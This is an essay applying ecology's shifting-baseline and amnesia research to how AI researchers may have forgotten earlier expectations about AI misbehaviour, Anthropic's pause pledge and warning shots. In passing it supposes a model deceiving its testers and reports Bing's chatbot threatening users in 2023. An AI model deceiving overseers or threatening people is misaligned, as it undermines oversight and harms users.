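# Personal and generational amnesia among AI researchers and developer staff

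## Two ways a group forgets what was once normal

Shifting baseline syndrome is a change in what people accept as normal, caused by lost experience or lost memory of earlier conditions. A baseline is what a person treats as normal when judging whether something has changed. Ecologists developed the idea to explain why people put up with damage to nature that earlier generations would have found shocking. They distinguish generational amnesia, in which newcomers never learn what things were like before they came, from personal amnesia, in which people who were there come to believe that things were always as they are now. Both could occur among AI researchers and the staff of companies that develop AI. Some years ago, people in these groups had expectations about how AI systems might misbehave and how everyone would respond, and it is unclear how well people in the field still know what those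 expectations were.

### Fish stocks and Houston children

The term "shifting baseline syndrome" comes from fisheries science. In *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, Pauly (1995) observed that each generation of scientists in his own field took the stocks at the start of their careers as the baseline and measured later losses from there. By the time the next generation started work, the stocks had shrunk further, and the smaller stocks became the new baseline. If a stock falls by 40% during each of three successive careers, each scientist can accurately report a 40% loss, but the stock has fallen by 78% overall.

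*Environmental Views and Values of Children in an Inner-City Black Community* (Kahn and Friedman, 1995) reports interviews with 72 children in the first, third and fifth grades in Houston, then among the most polluted cities in the United States. Two-thirds said they knew about air and water pollution, and many could explain it well, but only one-third thought that Houston had any. Kahn's later essay, *Environmental Amnesia*, argues that people can see that a place is polluted only if they have known a cleaner one, and most of these children had not. This is rather thin evidence of amnesia between generations, because the figures include no older group for comparison, and a seven-year-old may know the word "pollution" from school without connecting it to the smell of a refinery.

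Kahn later called the phenomenon environmental generational amnesia. In *Environmental Generational Amnesia* (2026), he defines it as each generation building its idea of a normal natural world from the one it encountered in childhood. Pauly's scientists, by contrast, formed their baselines as working adults. In *Reflections on: The Importance of Children Interacting with Big Nature* (2026), Kahn thinks this difference makes his version less hopeful, because historical records and current knowledge can correct the error in Pauly's account, whereas a baseline from early childhood is more deeply entrenched. In Venkatesh's interview with him, *Environmental amnesia is constricting our intellect*, Kahn said that people who later learn about environmental problems still judge them against what was normal in their childhood.

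AI researchers form their professional baselines as adults, so Pauly's model fits them better, and if Kahn is right about the difference, their baselines should be easier to correct. Childhood may still matter for the wider public. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) hypothesises that younger people, who grew up with talking software, attribute minds to AI more readily, while older users who revise their view may find the change more destabilising. This hypothesis is untested, and it concerns where people draw the line between persons and machines rather than what professionals expect to go wrong.

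### Definitions, conditions and outcomes

*Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (Papworth, Rist and colleagues, 2009) made the distinction between the two kinds testable. In generational amnesia, knowledge disappears because younger people are not aware of past conditions. In personal amnesia, individuals forget their own experience and come to believe that present conditions also held in the past.

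Later writers have sometimes used the term more broadly. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* (Whitehead and Hare, 2025) describes personal amnesia as any mismatch between the change a person perceives and the change that occurred. Taken literally, this would include someone who vividly remembers a change that never happened. The narrower sense is more useful because it predicts the direction of the error, with people remembering the past as more like the present than it was. Whitehead and Hare also point out that the word "amnesia" marks the loss as unconscious. A researcher who says she cannot recall what she thought in 2021 knows there is a gap in her memory and can go and look, whereas someone with personal amnesia is unaware of the gap.

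Papworth and colleagues set two conditions for identifying the syndrome. The change must be real, and the investigator must check people's perceptions against independent data. If nothing has changed, an old fisherman's stories of better days may just be nostalgia. The independent data is needed because a disagreement between old and young doesn't show which of them is wrong. When both conditions are met, differences in perception by age or experience point to generational amnesia, and a belief that the past was like the present points to personal amnesia.

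Each outcome in their table pairs what happened with what people believe happened. The right-hand column below adds an invented AI example about whether most researchers now expect a company to hold back a model that has deceived its testers, and whether most did in 2021.

| Outcome | What happened | What people believe | Invented AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate static perception | No change | No change | Researchers did not expect a delay in 2021, do not now, and recall this correctly |
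| Memory illusion without a change | No change | Things changed | They never expected a delay, but recall a time when everybody did |
| Memory illusion about a real change | Change | Things changed, in a way the data contradict | They have stopped expecting a delay, but recall that the field became stricter |
| Generational amnesia | Change | Older or more experienced people know of it; newcomers do not | Veterans recall that researchers used to expect a delay; newcomers have no idea |
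| Personal amnesia | Change | People who were there think the past was like the present | Veterans say that nobody serious ever expected a delay |
| Change blindness | Change | People who were there have not noticed it | Veterans assume that the field still expects a delay |

If old and young alike describe the change correctly, nobody has forgotten anything.

Some of these rows are hard to tell apart with a questionnaire alone. A memory illusion without a change can look exactly like generational amnesia, since in both cases older people report a change and younger people do not. Only independent data can show whether the change happened. Personal amnesia and change blindness are also easy to confuse, because people with either will say that nothing has changed. It helps to ask about the past and the present separately and check each answer. Someone with personal amnesia describes the present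 correctly and the past wrongly. Someone with change blindness applies an old picture to the present, so he describes current conditions poorly but may describe earlier ones quite well.

### What a generation and a baseline are in AI

Among AI researchers, the equivalent of a generation is an entry cohort, meaning the people who joined the field, or one organization, in the same period. This is close to the ecological usage, since Pauly also defined generations by career rather than birth year. In *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, a review of 73 studies, Soga and Gaston (2024) accepted years of experience (in fishing, for example) in place of age. But AI cohorts are short. Soga and Gaston included only studies whose participants' ages spanned more than five years, which is longer than the whole period since ChatGPT appeared. An AI cohort of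 two or three years makes sense as a unit only because conditions changed so much in that time.

For AI, the baseline has three parts: how systems behaved at the time, what people expected later systems to do, and how people said they, their employers or governments would respond if it happened. Fisheries have a ready counterpart only for the first. The number of fish in the sea didn't depend on what anyone believed, and catch records or surveys can sometimes recover it. An expectation leaves a trace only if somebody wrote it down or told someone. The condition that the change be real therefore has to be met separately for each part, and for expectations that requires dated statements from the time.

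The analogy also fails in another way. A depleted stock is depleted whatever people think of it, but a drop in researchers' alarm does not necessarily mean they have forgotten anything. A researcher who no longer fears some kind of misbehavior has amnesia only if they forgot the fear, and they may instead have dropped it because the evidence went against it.

The end of 2022 is a natural dividing line between veterans, who entered the field before then, and newcomers, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Adam Gleave, who heads the AI safety organization FAR.AI, recalled in his *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* that the first workshop in the series took place a few months after the release. By then, he said, ChatGPT had begun to make the wider world aware of the power and risks of AI systems. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) likewise dates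 the world's attention to AI from 2023, and describes pre-trained models, which learn from large bodies of general data before being put to a particular use, as a new paradigm for the field. Newcomers entered a field that the public was watching and whose best-known product was already in use.

This dividing line marks a change in public attention more than in technique, though. GPT-3, the model family ChatGPT descends from, dates from 2020, so someone who started in 2021 already took large language models for granted. The line also groups people with twenty years in the field with those who arrived in the summer of 2022. A different date may divide the groups better for any particular expectation, so a careful study would try several.

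### Why personal amnesia may matter more here

In ecology, slow changes span lifetimes. Nobody alive remembers wolves in the wild in Scotland, so there is no personal memory of them left to fade. The change in AI since the end of 2022 has taken less than four years. Somebody who was thirty when ChatGPT came out is now thirty-three or thirty-four, and may well be in the same job. If the field has forgotten what it expected in 2021, the main reason cannot be that the people who knew have died or retired.

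This leaves more to be explained by personal amnesia, which Papworth and colleagues say can matter over periods of years to decades. Four years is well within that range. Generational amnesia may still be important. A field that takes in many people quickly can change its average view even if no veteran forgets anything, because veterans become a small minority and nobody asks them. Which effect is larger depends on how many people came, how many left and what the veterans still remember, none of which can be inferred from the timing.

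The two kinds of amnesia call for different remedies. If veterans remember what newcomers never knew, getting them to talk to each other should help. If the veterans have revised their memories, the same conversations will do harm, because newcomers will hear from people who seem authoritative that things were always like this. Someone who wrongly assumes generational amnesia therefore makes the error harder to correct, and checking the veterans' recollections against documents is easy by comparison.

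### The missing study, and its nearest relatives

No known study tests AI researchers or developer staff for either kind of amnesia. Such a study would compare what they now say they used to expect of AI systems, and of the response to misbehavior, with what they or people in their position put on record at the time. The gap is perhaps not surprising, since ecologists have rarely tested scientists either. About 80% of the measures in Soga and Gaston's review concern fishers, farmers and others in primary industries, although Pauly's original complaint was about scientists.

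*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) is the closest thing to a test in AI, though it studied the public. It used 1,260,967 votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and pick one, call a tie or declare both bad. All the votes were on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. The rise remained after controlling for the prompts, the models and the website's interface.

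The design separates change within people from change between cohorts, which a test for the two amnesias would also need to do. Among voters active for at least a month, individual voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers also started out harsher, with each month of later arrival adding 1.25 points to the chance that a person's first recorded vote on a given pair was "both are bad". So AI users' standards for what is acceptable changed in both ways within months.

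Meanwhile the share of "both are bad" votes across all models ended close to where it began. It was 19.4% in May 2023, fell as low as 13.8%, and was at its highest, 20.6%, in August 2024. Over the same period the models improved so much that an average one from the end would be expected to score about 78% against one from the start. Anyone comparing only the first and last overall figures would have concluded that little had changed. A survey that found AI researchers equally worried in two years could mislead in the same way if they had meanwhile changed their idea of what is worth worrying about.

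But this is evidence about voters' standards, not their memory. Nobody asked the voters how they would have judged the same answers a year earlier, and a voter who had become much pickier might have been well aware of the change. Chen and colleagues also identify voters by network address, which more than one person can share, and they cannot rule out that the people who started voting later were different kinds of people, in addition to having seen different things.

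*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) has more relevant participants but the same limitation. Scientists rated the same human-written research idea on two occasions, among AI-generated ideas, and their ratings shifted, possibly because the AI ideas they saw in between had moved their implicit baseline. The study measured how they judged the idea each time, not whether they remembered their earlier judgement.

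All of this work lacks a record of what people believed beforehand. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) proposes that studies of how people experience AI should routinely report what participants thought "AI" was before the study began, so that each study can later serve as an "empirical timestamp". If surveys also asked AI researchers what misbehavior they expected from AI and what response they expected to it, and linked the answers to respondents, a later investigator could ask the same people the same questions and see who had forgotten their earlier expectations.

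## What ecologists found when they tested for each kind

Ecologists have found generational amnesia much more often than personal amnesia, but most of their studies could only have detected the generational kind. An ordinary survey will show whether old and young people describe the past differently. To find personal amnesia, an investigator also has to know what each person lived through and check their account against a record. The designs of the few studies that have done this are the closest available template for testing AI researchers.

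### A village survey with a record to check against

Papworth and colleagues applied their own conditions in a Yorkshire village, where they asked 50 residents about the local birds and used bird counts as the independent record. They chose some species whose numbers had risen and some whose numbers had fallen. This was a useful precaution because someone who thinks everything was better in the past will say that every bird used to be more common, which is wrong for the rising species and right for the falling ones only by luck.

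Older villagers were more accurate than younger ones about which birds had been common 20 years earlier, but not about which were common at the time of the survey. Generational amnesia predicts this combination. If the older villagers simply knew more about birds, they should have done better on both questions.

Papworth and colleagues also found signs of personal amnesia, since 36% of the villagers named the same three species for both periods. This figure probably overstates how common it was. Some of these people may have had change blindness and described the birds of 20 years earlier for both periods, and a villager who could name only three common birds would also have given the same answer twice. The figure represents 18 people at most, so the share in a larger group could easily be a quarter or a half.

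The same paper also examined two groups of African hunters, but these studies were inconclusive. No independent record was good enough to show how the hunters' prey had changed over the period they described, so older hunters who reported a steeper decline may have been exaggerating.

Jones's doctoral thesis, *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2021), makes a similar criticism of a study of three generations of fishermen in the Gulf of California. The oldest fishermen knew of five times as many species as the youngest, and identified serious declines at four times as many fishing sites. Jones argues that, without a statistical comparison with biological data, these results mainly show that the fishermen's experience differed with age.

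### Age differences across 73 studies

Soga and Gaston's review is the best source on how often old and young people disagree about the past. The 73 studies contained 77 separate measures of what people perceived, from 30 countries. For each measure, Soga and Gaston recorded whether older or younger people held the higher baseline, meaning that they remembered better conditions or perceived more change. Thirteen had results too mixed to classify. Older people held the higher baseline in 55 of the other 64, or 86%. If age made no difference, we would expect 32, so this result is very unlikely to be chance.

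Still, the method is crude because Soga and Gaston gave each measure one vote. A measure from a small study with a tiny age difference counted as much as one from a large study with a huge difference, and neither had to be statistically significant. They did this because the studies were too different from each other, and often too poorly reported, for a proper meta-analysis. The 86% therefore measures how consistently the difference ran in one direction, not how much people had lost sight of. Including the 13 unclear measures in the total lowers the share to 71%.

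The difference seems to vary a lot. In one Alaskan study, the proportion of people who thought water had become worse or scarcer was over 70% lower among younger generations than older ones. Other studies found almost no difference.

The underlying studies also have problems. Soga and Gaston gave them an average quality score of 2.0 out of 5, which they class as moderate. Only half considered any possible confounding factor, such as gender, and none compared the people who answered with those who did not.

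Publication bias may have inflated the result too. Older people held the higher baseline in 22 of the 23 classifiable measures about the depletion of natural resources, most of which concerned fisheries, but in only 24 of 31 about climate. The decline in fish stocks may have been more obvious than changes in the climate. Fisheries researchers also often set out to look for an age difference, and Soga and Gaston suspect that some who found none did not publish.

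Another reason for caution in applying the result to AI researchers is that the review relies heavily on fishers, farmers and similar groups, who depend on the conditions they describe and often have decades of direct experience of them. Among other people, the older ones held the higher baseline in 12 of 14 classifiable measures, so the pattern does not seem limited to farming and fishing. But 14 measures is a small sample, and few of them concerned scientists.

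Most of the studies also lacked precise information about how the local environment had changed, so Soga and Gaston could not determine how much memory illusions had affected the answers. They think the effect was probably small, because almost all the studies took place where the environment really was deteriorating. That is a fair reason to doubt that older people invented a decline, but a weaker reason to doubt that they exaggerated one.

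The review provides very little evidence about personal amnesia. If older people have forgotten what they saw, their answers will resemble those of younger people, and a comparison by age will show no difference. Every study in the review also questioned people only once, so none could track how a person's account of the past changed. The 86% is evidence that older people often remember things younger people don't know, but it doesn't show how much older people have forgotten.

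### A larger test on the British public

Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020) tested for both kinds of amnesia with more people and a much longer biological record. For *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, they questioned 330 people in southeast England about ten bird species. Jones's thesis reprints the study in full.

Each participant ranked the species they recognised from most to least abundant, once for the present and once for when they were 18. The researchers used bird survey data from 1966 to 2017 to construct the correct rankings for the participant's county in both periods. They compared the rankings using a correlation coefficient that is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

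The researchers first compared the correct rankings for the two periods to make sure that each participant had lived through some change. They excluded two young participants who had not.

Age made no difference to how well people ranked the birds of the present. For the past, the correlation between people's rankings and the record rose by 0.007 for each year of age. This is a fairly large effect over a lifetime, since it implies a 60-year-old would score 0.28 higher than a 20-year-old, despite having to think back more than 40 years instead of two. But older people were no better at saying whether each species had increased or declined.

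Jones and colleagues interpret the difference in the rankings as generational amnesia. I think the evidence is weaker than that, because they asked people of different ages about different years.

 

A 25-year-old who misdescribes the birds of seven years earlier is wrong about a time she lived through, which is different from never having learned what birds were like before her time. She may have paid less attention to birds at 18 than older participants did at that age. Jones accepts that the generations may have had different contact with nature in childhood, although old and young participants reported similar contact when surveyed. A cleaner test would ask everyone about the same year, as Papworth and colleagues did in Yorkshire, and would include people who were not there at the time.

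To test for personal amnesia, the researchers looked at the 199 participants who had lived through some change and had lived in the region both at age 18 and at the time of the survey. Of these, 37 (19%) gave exactly the same ranking for both periods. The researchers counted only four of the 37 (2% of the 199) as showing personal amnesia, because only those four also had the present ranking exactly right.

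That criterion is so strict that a participant who believed nothing had changed would have failed it by putting two of today's birds in the wrong order. But the 19% also includes people who were stuck in the past and people who were wrong about both periods, so the rate of personal amnesia in this sample is probably between 2% and 19%. The Yorkshire figure of 36% is more comparable to the 19% than to the 2%, and it may be higher partly because naming the same three birds twice is easier than putting up to ten in the same order twice.

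The researchers also recruited through conservation charities, bird groups and academic contacts, so their participants were probably more interested in birds than most of the British public. People who care less about birds might have forgotten more, or might never have noticed much about birds in the first place.

The study also tested whether shifted baselines reduce support for conservation. Participants scored how much conservation attention each species needed, from 0 to 5. For the house sparrow, which had declined by 70% since 1977, each year of a participant's age raised the odds of a higher score by 3.6%, so a 20-year age difference roughly doubled the odds. The effect for the tree pipit was similar, at 3.1% a year. The study found no age effect for the cuckoo, the other species in steep decline, although the paper's abstract gives the impression that the effect held for all three.

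Forgetting may not explain these differences. Older people also gave higher scores to the blue tit and the goldfinch, both of which had become more common, so they may just care more about protecting birds. The tree pipit provides more direct evidence. Participants who thought its numbers were stable had 85% lower odds of giving it a higher score than those who knew it was declining. This at least links a mistaken belief about change to less concern, though the result is based on 110 people and is only just statistically significant.

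### Professionals who work with records

Bird enthusiasts are a poor substitute for the scientists Pauly had in mind. For a second study in her thesis, Jones worked with Turvey and Papworth to interview 44 people who were a closer match. They managed or monitored birds on English nature reserves, and included wardens, site managers, ecologists and volunteers.

To compare colleagues, the researchers interviewed two people from the same reserve where possible, which gave them 18 pairs. On average, the more experienced colleague had first visited the reserve 26 years earlier and the less experienced one seven years earlier. Each person estimated how many breeding pairs of six species the reserve had now, how many it could hold if staff managed it entirely for that species, and how many it should aim for. Three of the species had declined nationally, including the nightingale, which was down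 by 93%, and three had increased.

If generational amnesia were at work, the experienced members should have given higher maximum figures for the declining species, because they had seen more of them. The experience groups did not differ significantly for any species on any of the three questions. Participants also ranked the species by conservation priority. Of the four species the researchers could analyse, experience mattered only for the nuthatch, which had become more common and which the more experienced participants gave a higher priority.

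One explanation is that people who work with records do not need to have seen past conditions themselves. Jones suggests that training, setting targets together and access to long-term data may give newcomers much the same picture as their older colleagues. She also cites a study by Muldrow and colleagues of 54 coral reef experts in Florida, which found no effect of age or experience on their baselines. Only 17% of them said they relied on their own perceptions over other sources of data when making decisions.

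Jones also cites in support a study by Cook and colleagues, who checked conservation practitioners' judgements of vegetation and found no effect of experience. That study is weak evidence about baselines either way, because it concerned the condition of the vegetation at the time, and generational amnesia does not predict disagreement about the present.

The reserve study's small size limits what it can tell us. With 18 pairs, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.7 standard deviations or larger. Jones calculated that detecting the differences she observed in the maximum figures would take 119 to 850 pairs, depending on the species, while England probably has only about 250 suitable pairs. She concludes that any effect would be too small to matter in practice.

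This conclusion is somewhat circular, because the calculation takes its effect sizes from the same 18 pairs. If those pairs agreed unusually well by chance, the calculation will also underestimate the true effect. The study gives some reason to doubt that experienced and inexperienced staff differ enormously, but a moderate difference is still quite possible.

The main question, how many nightingales a reserve could hold, was also indirect. It calls for judgement about habitat, and someone may answer it well without knowing how many nightingales there used to be. Jones reports that the more experienced participants were more likely to feel uncomfortable with the hypothetical, which may have affected their answers.

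The researchers also compared colleagues' estimates only with each other, not with past counts from the reserve. A warden who had forgotten how many birds there once were might give the same estimate as a colleague who had never known. The null result is therefore evidence against generational amnesia but not personal amnesia, and a study of AI researchers with the same design would have the same limitation.

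Like the reserve staff, AI researchers work with documents all the time. But counting birds is part of managing a reserve, and national surveys provide comparable figures going back to the 1960s. An AI researcher can usually do her job without looking up what colleagues expected of AI systems several years ago. Even the reserve staff left a good deal unwritten, and one participant said, "Things that we think we will remember are never recorded."

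A study of AI staff might also need more people than these examples suggest. Elsewhere in the thesis, Jones found that a sample covering only a narrow range of experience could need up to 45% more participants for the same statistical power. Entry cohorts in AI are only a few years apart. Rapid change may compensate for this, since two researchers who joined three years apart may have met very different systems, but it would be unwise to count on it.

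### Baselines in the written record

All of these tests use the independent record as the standard for judging people's perceptions. This is reasonable for systematic bird counts. It is less safe for written descriptions of conditions, because the writer also judged those conditions against a personal baseline.

In *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia*, Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for such baselines in Chinese records of droughts and floods. They used official histories, local gazetteers and other documents from the Yellow River basin to grade each year from 1470 to 1900 on a five-level scale from severely dry to severely wet. They then compared the grades with a tree-ring index of wet and dry years, which does not depend on anyone's idea of normal weather.

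The two sources agreed only modestly. They gave the same level in 39% of the 208 years that could be compared, and most disagreements were between neighbouring levels. Their rank correlation was 0.19, on a scale from −1 to 1.

To test whether the chroniclers had judged each year against recent experience, Song and colleagues recalculated the tree-ring index using a sliding window. For a 30-year window, they took each year's value, subtracted the average of the 30 years ending in that year, and divided by the standard deviation of those 30 years. A year of ordinary rainfall after three wet decades therefore came out as dry, which is how it might have seemed to a 30-year-old. This adjustment should have improved the match with the chroniclers' records if they had judged the weather by what they had recently lived through, and worsened it if they had used a fixed long-term standard.

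The match improved only slightly. Over the whole period, the largest gain was 5.37%, which raises the correlation from 0.19 to 0.20. When Song and colleagues divided the period into overlapping 200-year segments, the best window averaged 33 years and the largest gain was 19.65%. Even a gain of that size would raise a correlation of 0.19 only to about 0.23.

Even these gains may be partly due to chance, because trying many windows and reporting the best one tends to produce some improvement. In four of the 12 segments, the original correlation was not statistically significant. The tree rings are also an imperfect standard. Their correlation with measured rainfall in the twentieth century was only 0.35, so some of the disagreement with the archives must come from the trees. The most suggestive result is that the best windows were mostly between 20 and 40 years long, or roughly one generation.

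Song and colleagues built an agent-based model, a simulation in which many observers follow simple rules, to see what could produce this pattern. New observers enter each year, record the weather for part of their lives and then disappear. An observer has a 10% chance of recording a year that matches their baseline, and the chance rises towards 60% as the year becomes more extreme. The shared archive then loses 40% of what the observers write.

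The researchers ran the model with two baselines. In one version, each observer compared the weather with what he had lived through. In the other, every observer compared it with the whole shared archive. The researchers then applied the same sliding windows to the simulated records. When observers relied on lived experience, the match was best with a window of about a generation, as in the real archives. When they relied on the shared archive, the match kept improving as the window grew longer.

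This makes lived experience a plausible explanation, but the result is nearly built into the model. Its observers can remember only their own lifetimes, so the best window unsurprisingly depends almost entirely on their lifespan. The result shows that generational amnesia is enough to produce the pattern and that one kind of shared baseline is not, though other explanations remain possible.

The model also leaves out personal amnesia, because its observers remember everything they have lived through. Real chroniclers may have forgotten much of their youth. A 60-year-old who clearly remembered only the last 25 years would also judge the weather against a short period, and someone reading only the archives could not tell him from a younger man with a perfect memory.

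The basic point about written records is convincing despite the small gains. The archives contain many comparisons with recent years, such as an October 1746 report that the Tao River had risen more than in previous years. A later reader can tell from this that the river was unusually high for the 1740s, but not whether it was high by the standards of the 1600s.

Old documents about AI have the same limitation when they describe how systems behaved. If a researcher called a model's behavior "alarming" in 2021, a reader today needs to know what the model did to compare its behavior with a current model's. This is less of a problem when an investigator is studying what people expected, because she then wants to recover the writer's own idea of normal.

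## Fixing the earlier baseline from dated documents

The first step in testing AI researchers for amnesia is to establish what people in the field expected or promised at an earlier date, using documents written by that date instead of anyone's memory. This works well for formal promises, because companies publish them with dates and version numbers, but less well for expectations, which people often leave vague or never write down.

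Three examples show the difference: Anthropic's pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, early statements about what a warning shot would lead to, and OpenAI's decisions to hold back models in 2019 and 2026. A warning shot is a visible AI failure, short of catastrophe, that people expected to alert the world to greater danger.

### The procedure

The investigator should first choose a date before the events that may have changed people's minds. For expectations about how the world would respond to AI misbehavior, the end of 2022 works well because Microsoft's Bing chatbot began alarming its users in February 2023. For a promise, the natural choice is the day it was made. The date also determines who was present and so could have forgotten. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made its pledge in September 2023, so a researcher who entered the field that spring arrived too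 late for the end-of-2022 baseline but was there for the pledge.

The next step is to collect documents written by the chosen date and note what kinds of statements each contains. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to pausing under certain conditions and expected its stricter safeguards to become relevant within a year or two. It also guessed what more dangerous models would be able to do, and warned that the final version would probably look very different. An investigator who recorded that guess as a promise would later wrongly conclude that Anthropic had broken a promise.

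She also needs to record who held each view and how common it was. A company's policy shows its official position, but not how many employees agreed. Five essays by people who read each other's work may count as only one independent opinion. A survey is the best evidence of how common a view was, if someone asked the right question at the time.

Finally, investigators need a dated document for the present state too, because they can have change blindness like anyone else and may wrongly think they know how things stand. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on February 24, 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by July 8. Version 3.0 is therefore the right document for February 2026, but an investigator describing the policy that autumn would need a later one.

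An investigator who wants to know what the field expected before an event would do better to collect everything written on the question beforehand that she can find, including the failed predictions. After an AI system does something alarming, people circulate the old essay that predicted it and ignore the ones that predicted something else. Relying on that essay is the easiest mistake, and it will lead her to conclude that the field expected the behavior and that colleagues who now seem surprised must have forgotten.

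Someone reading old documents may also mistake one community's view for the whole field's. Much of the early writing about the dangers of AI appeared on a few websites, such as the forum LessWrong, whose regular readers worried about those dangers more than most AI researchers did. An engineer who never visited these sites cannot have forgotten the predictions made there.

Later accounts can mislead even when written by people who know the subject very well, as the history of Anthropic's pledge shows. Relying on them is the most tempting error because they are usually clearer and easier to find than the originals.

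### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic built its 2023 policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. It committed to pausing the development of more capable models, or delaying their release, whenever it could not comply with the safeguards for their level.

The policy included a procedure for deciding when to pause. Anthropic would test a model for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without improvements in technique. It designed the tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous. If a model triggered the warning and the next level's safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the model was in fact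 close to the next level, training would not resume until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

When Anthropic announced the policy, it said the system implicitly required a temporary pause in training if safety procedures fell behind. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government's call for such policies, Anthropic described the commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

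The pledge had exceptions from the beginning. Anthropic could amend the policy with its board's approval, after consulting a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It also said it could imagine loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state or other clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, but the exception was now much broader. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer, no longer necessarily a rogue state, passed one of its danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

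Version 3.0 removed the general pledge. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It would still delay development in two situations, both involving models that could automate or greatly accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead, and the commitment lasts only while it believes the lead is significant. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic would delay until it matched them.

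Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Telling whether a model had crossed a threshold was harder than the company had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. This left it with a weak case for asking other companies to act. Governments had also moved slowly, and a company might be unable to reach the highest levels of security alone.

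Another reason, according to Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, was that the old policy put distorting pressure on the company's risk assessments (*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). Williams and Freund explain that the pressure arose because declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

The same essay shows how later accounts can be wrong. Karnofsky writes that the policy "always" said Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers were not adhering to similar ones. The 2023 version did not say this. It mentioned a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, which is a far narrower case than a competitor with weaker safeguards. Karnofsky may have been thinking of a 2023 essay by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which suggested a broader exception. He had worked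 with METR on the idea of such policies, and joined Anthropic full-time only in January 2025.

Karnofsky's account makes the 2023 pledge look weaker than it was, but Anthropic made the opposite mistake about the 2025 pledge in the introduction to version 3.0. It wrote that its previous policy had committed it to reducing risk regardless of what other developers did, although that policy contained the broader exception. Williams and Freund say in their main text that the commitment was always conditional, and explain only in a footnote how narrow the original condition was.

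The documents show that Anthropic published a specific pledge to pause in 2023, weakened it in 2024 and dropped its general form in 2026, but not whether it would have kept the pledge. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, so it never publicly had to choose between pausing and breaking the pledge.

They also don't show how many people believed the pledge. Williams and Freund say they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the company closely, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think it broke its commitments. All three were writing in 2026, so their accounts are weak evidence of what anyone expected in 2023. To find that out, an investigator would need comments that staff and outsiders wrote when the policy first appeared.

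### What people expected of a warning shot

Expectations about warning shots are harder to pin down, partly because the people who wrote about them before 2023 disagreed.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a series of AI accidents, including a driverless truck crashing and a drone firing on civilians. In his scenario, the accidents lead to public debate and calls for tighter regulation, but later systems have fewer accidents, so people wrongly conclude that smarter AI is safer. In *What failure looks like* (March 2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested that the world might not manage a response until there was a clear warning shot. He also worried that people might become so good at fixing small failures that no medium-sized one would occur.

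In his October 2022 essay *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute saw little reason to expect governments to respond sensibly to an AI failure. His main evidence was that COVID-19 had not led them to stop gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them.

In March 2020, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked which warning shots were most plausible, defining a warning shot as an event that makes many of the relevant people substantially more worried about the risks of AI. A warning shot in this sense always leads to a response, because an event that everybody ignored would not count. An investigator who mixed Kokotajlo's statements with those of Soares could therefore record a difference in how they use the term as a disagreement about the facts.

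All four writers were unusually concerned about AI catastrophe, and three of them posted these pieces on LessWrong. The research group AI Impacts surveyed a broader group of 738 machine learning researchers in 2022, and 69% thought society should give AI safety research more priority than it did. But this opinion about priorities is little evidence of what they thought an AI failure would lead to.

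Before comparing these expectations with events, the investigator should decide what counts as a response. One possible scale goes from no change, to changes to the product, to a pause by the developer responsible, to a pause by other developers or a binding law. Without such a scale, almost any outcome can seem to confirm what somebody expected.

Bing's chatbot is near the bottom of the scale. Soon after Microsoft launched it in February 2023, the chatbot threatened some users and told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him. On February 17, Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 turns a day, but it began to relax the limits within days. OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-4, on March 14, and Microsoft revealed that Bing had been running on it all along. Later that month, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than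 GPT-4. The letter came after the release of GPT-4 as well as the problems with Bing, and the major developers did not pause.

This fits Soares's expectation, but Bing may have been a poor test of it. The chatbot could say alarming things but had little ability to act on them. Christiano had in mind failures such as an automated company running off with its funds.

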